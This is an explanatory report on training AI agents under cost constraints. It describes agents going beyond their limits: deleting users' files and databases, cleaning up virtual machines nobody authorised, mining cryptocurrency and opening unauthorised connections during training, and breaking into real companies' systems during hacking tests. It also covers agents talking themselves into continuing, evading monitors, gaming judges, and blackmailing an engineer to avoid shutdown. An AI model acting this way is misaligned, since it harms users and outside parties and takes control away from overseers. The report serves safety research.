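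OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the remedy. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent received a reward if it did not revert them. This removes the main difficulty in measuring harm, because the simulated user's edits are known and the training program can check at the end whether they are still there. OpenAI mentions neither a separate cost nor a budget, so this is another combined reward, but a constraint would need the same kind of signal.

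OpenAI also built a test that measures how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. These are the scores it published, with 1 as the best possible:

| Model | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 |
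| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |

The upward trend is encouraging, but the models differ in many ways besides this training. Prompts also helped. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions new instructions to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), earlier models ran with extra cautionary prompts, which OpenAI dropped for GPT-5.6 so that the agent could work more independently. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in that comparison and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. Both scored only 0.44 on a stricter measure that also requires the agent to complete its difficult task correctly.

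An agent that did well on this test did poorly on a related one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports on long tasks in which the agent had to undo its own changes without touching the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work on these tasks. OpenAI then trained its agents on this skill as well, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.57. The harm was the same in both tests, but in the second the agent also had to remember which changes were its own.

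Agents could still cause the same harm in other ways. In July 2026, Techzine reported that developers had seen GPT-5.6 delete files and whole production databases. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team and whose explanation draws on a handful of reports. In the most common case, the model tried to change the setting for the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Rewarding an agent for not reverting edits doesn't teach it to check which folder a path points to.

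Most of these deletions happened when users had turned off the sandbox, which by default limits the agent's edits to the current project. A sandbox blocks every change outside the project, including those that no cost function covers, without needing to estimate harm or predict what the agent will do. It cannot protect files inside the project, which the agent has to be able to change, so training is most useful there.

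### Assigning blame across many steps

In Safe RLHF, the scorer can find the harmful words in the answer itself. An agent, however, can cause harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Its job may include reading a salary spreadsheet and posting a summary to a shared channel, but doing one after the other can reveal everyone's pay. A scorer that sees one action at a time would approve both. It needs the whole history, as GPT-4o had in MOSAIC, but there is more it can miss in a long history.

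Even when a whole episode is judged correctly, the judgment doesn't show which step was the mistake. In Chen and colleagues' version of Constrained GRPO, every step of a consultation gets the same advantage. If the agent asks five good questions and then wrongly treats the patient, training discourages the questions along with the treatment. This averages out over many consultations, because good questions also appear in those that end well. An agent that takes hundreds of steps would need many more episodes for it to average out.

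Penalizing individual steps avoids this but can penalize the wrong step. Suppose an agent deletes a configuration file at step 3 because it looks unused, and a test fails at step 40. A scorer that penalizes the step where the damage appears would penalize running the test. The agent could then reduce its penalty by not testing its work, which would leave the user with a broken program and no warning. In simulated control, TraCeS handled delayed verdicts by assigning the penalty to the step at which the estimated chance of a safe outcome fell. To do that here, its network would have to detect at step 3 that something still depends on the file.

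### Harm that depends on permission

The same command can be helpful or harmful depending on what the user wants. In one case from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1 to 3. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it ran its cleanup on numbers 5 to 7 without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. OpenAI attributes such behavior partly to a tendency to treat actions as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited them.

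A cost function for this harm therefore needs the user's wishes as an input. The Codex training could supply them because it simulated the user. Real users leave many of their wishes unstated, and a human evaluator reading the record afterward may not know what the user would have accepted.

One solution is to have the agent ask the user for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions designed to provoke mistakes. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of written rules on when to ask. The table shows how often each model caused an unwanted outcome, with and without that policy in its instructions.

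| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding the policy to GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions helped about as much with unauthorized transactions as switching to Astra without the policy. The policy made no difference to data leaks by Astra, perhaps because an agent won't ask about a disclosure it hasn't recognized.

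OpenAI also penalized unauthorized actions whenever they came up in Astra's training on other tasks. There is some evidence that this carried over. In a test that OpenAI built after training had ended, agents met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Astra looked for a way around it in 19 percent of attempts, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models differ in many other respects, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

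An agent that requests approval for every step never does anything unauthorized, but it takes up so much of the user's time that the user might as well do the work. A constraint on unauthorized actions would therefore need to be paired with one on needless questions, just as the GP agent needs a limit on needless referrals.

### One budget for many kinds of work

Safety Gym could use one budget because each policy learned one task. A general-purpose agent may edit a letter in one episode and move a customer database in the next, and an average over both can hide a high rate of harm in one of them. Suppose 90 percent of its tasks are letter edits, which it never gets wrong, and 10 percent are database moves. A budget that allows harm in 1 percent of tasks then lets it ruin one database in ten. If a company uses the agent only for database moves, the harm rate can reach 10 percent, although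 neither the policy nor the budget has changed.

The optimal policy would also concentrate the permitted harm in the tasks where carelessness brings the most reward, which may be the ones where mistakes are most serious.

A separate budget for each kind of task would prevent this, but someone would have to list the kinds in advance and measure the cost in each. A scorer's bias differs between tasks, so each kind would also need its own calibration. At Han's rate of 200 labels per question, fifty kinds of task with one question each would need 10,000 labeled episodes.

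## ROME and Claude: unforeseen harms in training and testing

Researchers had decided in advance to measure nearly all the harms discussed so far. In two cases from 2025 and 2026, however, AI agents did things to real computer systems that their developers had not expected. As far as is publicly known, neither developer had trained its agent under a cost budget, so the cases are not evidence of how well constrained training works. They do show which harms a cost function would have had to include.

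### What ROME did during training

ROME is a coding agent that a team at Alibaba built from a Qwen3 language model. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how ROME learned by working on software tasks, running programs as it went. For reinforcement learning, the team selected about 2,000 tasks whose results a program could check. Each attempt ran in its own sandbox, with rules limiting its network access, and received a single number as its reward.

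Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

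The agent had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine, of a kind that could let someone bypass the firewall. It had also used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks. There was no sign of a problem in the training measurements.

Mining would not have helped ROME pass its tests, so this harm differs from those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted values, where the agent gains reward by sacrificing something its objective leaves out. The team calls the mining a side effect of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. It may have happened because training on successful attempts also reinforces actions that didn't contribute to the success.

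The team responded by collecting more training data, with scenarios on security, staying within the user's limits, and honesty about what the agent has done. It then built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks, for example by tempting the agent to change protected system files while editing code. For later training, it produced example runs of these tasks that had no security problems. This teaches safe behavior by example, without a separate cost.

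The firewall's records and the agent's own logs agree, which is fairly good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the behavior is weaker. The team's account omits the logs, the number of episodes involved and a comparison with the model before this stage of training.

A controlled experiment makes this kind of event more plausible, though it does not confirm what happened at Alibaba. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained eight small language models on ordinary coding problems and rewarded them only for passing tests. They added background information to the prompt, such as a warning that developers might abandon a model that performed poorly. They checked the models' code for ten kinds of harm that the reward did not cover, including overloading the hardware and sending private data to outside servers.

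Given only background information, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful program in 74 percent of training runs. The other seven models did so in 3 to 29 percent. The prompts gave the models a motive, which ROME's tasks apparently did not.

### A cost for ROME

A cost function for ROME could assign a cost of 1 to any episode in which the agent tries to contact an address that is not on an approved list. A second cost could apply when the agent uses the graphics processors for anything the task does not require.

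The team could have written the first rule beforehand, since its sandbox software already had rules about network access. A rule about connections would probably have caught the cryptocurrency mining even if nobody had thought of it, because mining normally requires contact with outside machines. Such a rule also covers many other unlisted harms that depend on outside connections. The second rule is harder to apply, because a legitimate scientific program can also keep a processor fully busy, so a judge would have to know what the task calls for.

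The facts needed for the first rule are exact, but they have to reach the training program in a usable form. ROME's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so an alarm that identifies only a server doesn't show which episode to penalize. The training program also discards episodes from versions of the policy that are too old. If investigators need days to match an alarm to an episode, that episode will be too old to use by the time it is assigned a cost. Recording every attempted connection separately for each sandbox would solve both problems.

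The rule would block some legitimate work, such as downloading a software library from an unlisted site. This would have mattered little in ROME's training, because the team had already removed tasks that depended on unreliable outside services. But an agent that plans a trip or researches a question may need to visit hundreds of sites that nobody can list in advance.

A sandbox that can detect a forbidden connection can also block it, which prevents the harm but may not teach the agent anything. Counting blocked attempts as a cost could teach the agent to stop trying, without it doing damage while it learns. That would help if the agent later worked on a computer with weaker protection.

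### Four attacks on real systems

Claude is a family of language models made by Anthropic. Before releasing a new model, Anthropic tests its hacking skills in capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered another company's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar events.

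Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic first found. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

An outside company, Irregular, had built all four exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability.

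| Model | How the exercise went wrong | What the model did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut itself off from its target | Entered another organization's system and read one person's private information |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account |
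| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |
| Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet while looking for a route to its target | Published malicious software, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |

The public repository removed Mythos 5's software within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it.

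*Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) provides some independent confirmation of this incident, reporting that an outsider had identified the package from public traces before Anthropic named it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. A cost based on victims' complaints would therefore have stayed at zero for months.

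### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, largely because the models wrote in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the attacks to the configuration mistake and two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

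The best evidence of bias comes from showing a model the same information in two different settings. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the original had received during the attack, one at a time. The copies classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized only about 1 percent as signs of the real internet. Part of the difference arises because the fresh copies had to answer whether the outputs were real, while the original model did not have to consider the question. For the internal research model, Anthropic used a stretch in which the model was actively investigating whether the internet was real. The figures there were 66 percent for the fresh copies and 31 percent for the original model.

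To study recklessness, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

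Opus 4.7 instead recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. It therefore acted against the company in about two thirds of replays, whether or not it was given more evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, mostly harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

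The internal research model stopped when it recognized a real company, which made it seem the best behaved at first, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It stopped far more reliably when told that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, doing so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its run, but the command for doing so did not work.

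Anthropic warns that language models graded most of these experiments and that the absolute rates should be treated with caution. It has also given METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an initial eight weeks to investigate independently. METR does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about the speed of research at the company.

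### How often newer models do the same

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent.

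This is an improvement on Mythos 5 but not part of a steady trend. Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are older than all three, scored 21 and 22 percent. The test also somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the program running it is designed to provoke bad behavior.

The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their behavior here may not predict what they would do to a real company. However, Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation. A model that cannot reliably distinguish simulations from real systems risks taking actions on real systems that are acceptable only in a simulation.

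Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, but the training had included many simulated websites and applications, which may have made the models too quick to assume they were in a simulation when in doubt. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that nothing was real. In one example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card.

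Anthropic's decision to release the more usable of two versions of Mythos 5 may also have contributed. The training for one version included exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure. The released version was trained without these exercises and with a penalty for needless questions. Employees found it much more usable, and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two.

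Anthropic now considers removing those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a halfway point with a wider set of such exercises, and the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Treating biased reasoning as a separate cost with its own limit might have made this trade-off harder to overlook, but Anthropic was not tracking it closely at the time and so had no measure to constrain.

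### A cost for attacks outside the exercise

The natural way to write the missing cost is to charge for attacking a real system. This would fail in training. Let a be the average number of attacks per episode on systems outside the exercise, and q the share of those attacks that reach real systems. The average cost is then

C(π) = a · q

Developers seal their training environments so that q is zero. The average cost is then zero for every policy, however often it tries to attack outsiders, so the multiplier never rises. The cost would rise above zero only after the sealing had failed and someone had been harmed.

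Assigning a cost to every attack outside the permitted scope, real or simulated, avoids this problem because the average cost then equals a. The agent can learn the rule in a simulation, and it incurs the cost even if it is wrong about whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic's simulated exercise measured much the same thing.

Anthropic and Irregular could have written this cost before the tests, since they knew which machines belonged to each exercise. But like the agent, they wrongly believed the internet was out of reach, so a cost for using it would have seemed pointless.

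The scope would have to list specific machines and accounts. A rule that allowed attacks on "the target company" would not have helped with Opus 4.7, because a judge who knew only the name could have made the same mistake as the model. The agent also needs to be given the scope, or it can't tell which actions will incur the cost. Even that may not be enough when the agent runs for a long time. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into Mythos 5's transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier.

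Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked its testing partners to state the scope in every prompt and to give it to the monitors as well (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Boundaries should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because a statement that the agent has no internet access may be false. Partners should also check that each exercise has a solution, since agents tend to look for one elsewhere when the exercise has none.

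When an exercise can be solved within its scope, this constraint would block hardly any legitimate work. In professional security testing, though, a tester may discover a machine that belongs to the client but is missing from the list, and an agent under this constraint would have to stop and ask. A constraint against all hacking would be easier to write, but it would forbid the exercise.

A list of permitted machines is much less useful when the agent is supposed to use the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in separate tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept it. A person rejected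 the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

According to The Record, AISI said that its own choices in designing the test had "to some degree" made this possible. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic still judged the behavior severe in a later assessment. Contributing code to such a project is a normal use of the same website, so a list of addresses could not have separated the attack from ordinary work. The cost would have had to depend on what the code did and whether the contributors existed, and a judge would have been needed to assess both.

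### Judges that the agent can persuade

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The classifiers that screen its public models for hacking would have blocked all three. Another classifier, which checks each action that a coding agent proposes in Claude Code's automatic mode, would have stopped two. After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors to detect escapes from test environments, and these also catch the behavior reliably.

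This is good news for protecting the public, but a classifier that blocks an attack may still be unsuitable as a cost function. The hacking classifiers were triggered by the exercise's instructions before the model had acted. When applied only to the model's actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each transcript, many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic leaves them out of hacking tests for this reason. As a cost signal, they would penalize the permitted attack as well as the forbidden one, and they would raise so many false alarms that no policy could do the exercise and stay within a small cost budget.

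The other two judges could consider context more fully, and their results varied much more. The offline monitor in the table is a language model that reviews completed transcripts.

| Judge | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic-mode classifier | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 7% | Blocks 55% |
| Offline monitor, shown the model's reasoning | Flags about 1%, probably missing the incident | Detects the incident | Flags about 50% of actions in the attack |
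| Offline monitor, not shown the reasoning | Flags about 50% | Probably misses the incident | Not reported |

The automatic-mode classifier was rightly instructed not to block intended hacking exercises, but Anthropic suspects that it let the internal research model continue because it misclassified the attack as one.

The offline monitor missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Hiding the reasoning fixes that case but makes the monitor worse at detecting the internal research model's incident. That model's actions did not look harmful by themselves, and the monitor detected the incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm.

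If the cost came from a judge that reads the reasoning, constrained training could make the problem worse. The judge would assign a lower cost to an attack with a convincing excuse than to the same attack without one, so training would favor convincing excuses. The multiplier would fall as the judge became easier to persuade. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, out of concern that this teaches them to hide what they are thinking.

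Judging only actions avoids this incentive, but the agent can still learn to act in ways the judge misses. Before adding its new escape classifier to reinforcement learning environments, Anthropic modified it so that models would have no incentive to evade it. A learned cost, like the one in Safe RLHF, creates that incentive by design. A developer could use one judge for the cost and keep another out of training to check the result. But if both judges accept the same false claim that a target is simulated, the check will fail in the same cases as the constraint.

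## Covering unlisted harms: impact penalties and broad principles

A longer list of costs would have covered ROME's cryptocurrency mining, but another agent may cause harm that the list still omits. Two lines of research try to prevent harms without listing them. One penalizes the agent for disturbing its surroundings, including in ways no one anticipated. The other trains the agent on good conduct in general, in the hope that honesty and caution learned in some situations will carry over to others.

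Impact penalties resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal that a robot leave unchanged everything its objective omits, which is hard when nobody can list what to protect. Impact penalties don't need such a list because they measure how an action changes what the agent could do next.

### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

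reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the present state and β is a fixed weight. The baseline s′ is a state to compare s with, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing.

Their measure d is called relative reachability. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). If there are N possible states, then

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

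This is the average loss of reachability over all states. States that become easier to reach count as zero.

Suppose a robot can stand in one of two places in a room with a vase. The vase is either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. If we ignore distance, R is 1 for any state the robot can reach. If the robot walks around the vase, it can still reach all four states, and the penalty is zero. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so d is 2/4, or 0.5.

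A simpler safety rule requires only that the agent can return to its starting state. A penalty based on this rule is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It also fails in the *AI Safety Gridworlds* environment where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner or harmlessly aside, but even the harmless push leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state on either path. Relative reachability penalizes the harmless path less because a box in a corner cuts off many more states.

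Relative reachability still penalizes repeated damage too lightly. In a room with ten vases, each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can reach. Breaking the first vase adds a penalty of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, although the owner may value them equally.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies n auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. In the later version of the method, the agent's reward is

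R(s, a) − (β/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In the room with one vase, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 if the vase ends up intact and another gives 1 if the robot ends up by the window. Breaking the vase lowers the value of the first goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty is β/2. If the shortcut through the vase adds 0.2 in reward, the robot goes around once β exceeds 0.4.

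The designer can generate the goals at random, without knowing which ones matter. Turner and colleagues reason that damage that blocks many goals probably also blocks the one the designer should have specified. In a small world where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, five random goals were enough to stop it from doing so.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent facing shutdown could disable its off switch without penalty, because staying on only increases what it can do. The basic version of AUP still failed when tested on this case. It compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, but an agent that waited could still disable the switch afterward, so the penalty was small.

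### The SafeLife experiment

SafeLife is a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disrupt a pattern just by walking past it. Wainwright and Eckersley created SafeLife as a benchmark for side effects. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they judged that impact measures such as AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

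Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made the attempt. The agent earned reward for building gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green patterns, which the reward ignored. Training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what it saw into a single number.
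2. Using that number as the only auxiliary reward, a second network spent a million steps learning how much of it the agent could collect.
3. The agent learned its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for actions that changed the second network's estimate.

Nothing in this procedure identifies green cells as valuable. The comparison is with PPO trained on the task reward alone. Turner and colleagues gave the agents extra training on the second task in this table.

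| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building gray cells | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Building, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Building, while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About equal |

A penalty that made no reference to green cells therefore protected many of them, usually without reducing reward. The best figure needs some caution because it comes from the task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. In a separate set of runs on that task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO. The researchers also tested agents in the worlds used for training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO.

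It is also unclear why the method worked. In theory, more auxiliary goals should protect more things, but four or eight goals made the results worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also happened to guide the agent toward its task, because the agent sometimes learned faster with the penalty than PPO did without it.

A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting grid protected green cells better than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this cruder penalty usually earned nothing. An AUP agent can also become too cautious. It was more careful at five times the usual penalty weight and stopped moving at still higher weights.

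Later work has not produced a general measure of disturbance. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also used SafeLife, states that a side-effect metric that fits many settings is hard to define. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It replaces AUP's auxiliary values with scores from several judges and adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed violation to reach a target violation rate.

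### Where disturbance is a poor guide to harm

Many useful actions are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette, and use it to argue against a hard rule that an agent's actions must be reversible. With a penalty instead, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, while the few steps saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the loss of the vase. This works only if the reward reflects how much each task matters. If a careless designer offers a large reward for arriving quickly, the agent will break the vase to save time.

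A budget for disturbance that is large enough for cooking would also let the agent cause the same amount of measured damage on a task that requires none. A general-purpose agent sends messages, pays bills and publishes code, so a single budget would be either too small for its ordinary work or too large to prevent much damage.

Every impact measure also needs a baseline to compare against, and Krakovna and colleagues show how the obvious choices fail. In one example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline.

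Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but it misses delayed damage. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact. By the time the vase falls, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the comparison doesn't count the damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the world would develop after the action and after inaction. In a simple deterministic world, the program can compute this exactly, but an agent working on a company's computers would need a reliable model of everything that depends on its actions.

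With this baseline, inaction never incurs a penalty, even if an agent abandons a database move halfway.

Some serious harms hardly change what the agent can do. After posting everyone's salary in a shared channel, an agent can still reach nearly all the same files and complete nearly all the same tasks, so both measures may stay close to zero. If a designer included other people's knowledge in the state, the leak would count as irreversible, but so would harmless disclosures, such as telling a colleague when lunch starts. To penalize the salary leak more heavily, the designer would have to specify which facts are private, which is the kind of value judgment the measures were meant to avoid.

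Impact penalties can also fail to account for whether an action was permitted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An authorized submission might have changed the agent's options just as much, in which case a penalty based on that change would be the same for both.

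Access to another company's systems increases what an agent can do, so AUP, unlike relative reachability, would in principle penalize the break-ins by Claude models. But it would also penalize an agent for accepting a password from its user.

### Training on beneficial traits

Impact penalties are designed to avoid relying on judgments about what matters, whereas training on good conduct depends on them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on conversations designed to bring out 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and avoidance of unnecessary risk. A language model wrote the conversations, which covered 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

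These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power, but entirely on standard data. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran both models on 53 evaluations that other teams, inside and outside OpenAI, had built independently. These covered deception, cheating on tests, harmful agent behavior and other problems. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, and its average score was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines.

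The most relevant experiment for unlisted harms restricted the new conversations to health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with one significant decline. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the robot studies, because the model improved on tasks not mentioned in its training.

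Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two controls that help explain the result. In the first, they kept the conversations from all the fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, and none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. Seven improved significantly when they rewarded the traits, so the improvement came from what the training rewarded, not from the topics. In the second, a model trained without any health or science conversations still gave better answers about health.

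The trained model was also less affected by a prompt to give bad medical advice. Its average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the standard model.

How well this covers unlisted harms depends on how closely they resemble what the model practiced in training. A model that learns not to invent medical studies has practiced a form of honesty that also applies to reporting test results, but it has had much less practice at recognizing that a harmless-looking command will delete a backup. The averages are also little help in estimating how often any particular harm still occurs. On the coding tasks, 0.400 is a large improvement but far from a perfect score. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe their traits as a starting point for research, not an answer to which values AI systems should have.

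### Reasons carry further than examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compares narrow and broad training more directly. Its tests give an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one fictional scenario, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. They also tried training it on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios.

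| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with good behavior | 15% |
| About the same amount, with answers that also explained the ethical reasons | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of such dilemmas and reasons | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of ethical advice to users | About 1% |

On these scenarios, a large amount of narrow training worked as well as training on a small amount of advice. In a separate automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehavior, training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that narrow training is risky because it lowers the score on the test that would have revealed the problem but leaves most of the problem in place.

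A limit on the rate of blackmail could have the same effect. The measured rate would fall below the limit, but a developer who watched only that rate would learn nothing about sabotage or deception elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

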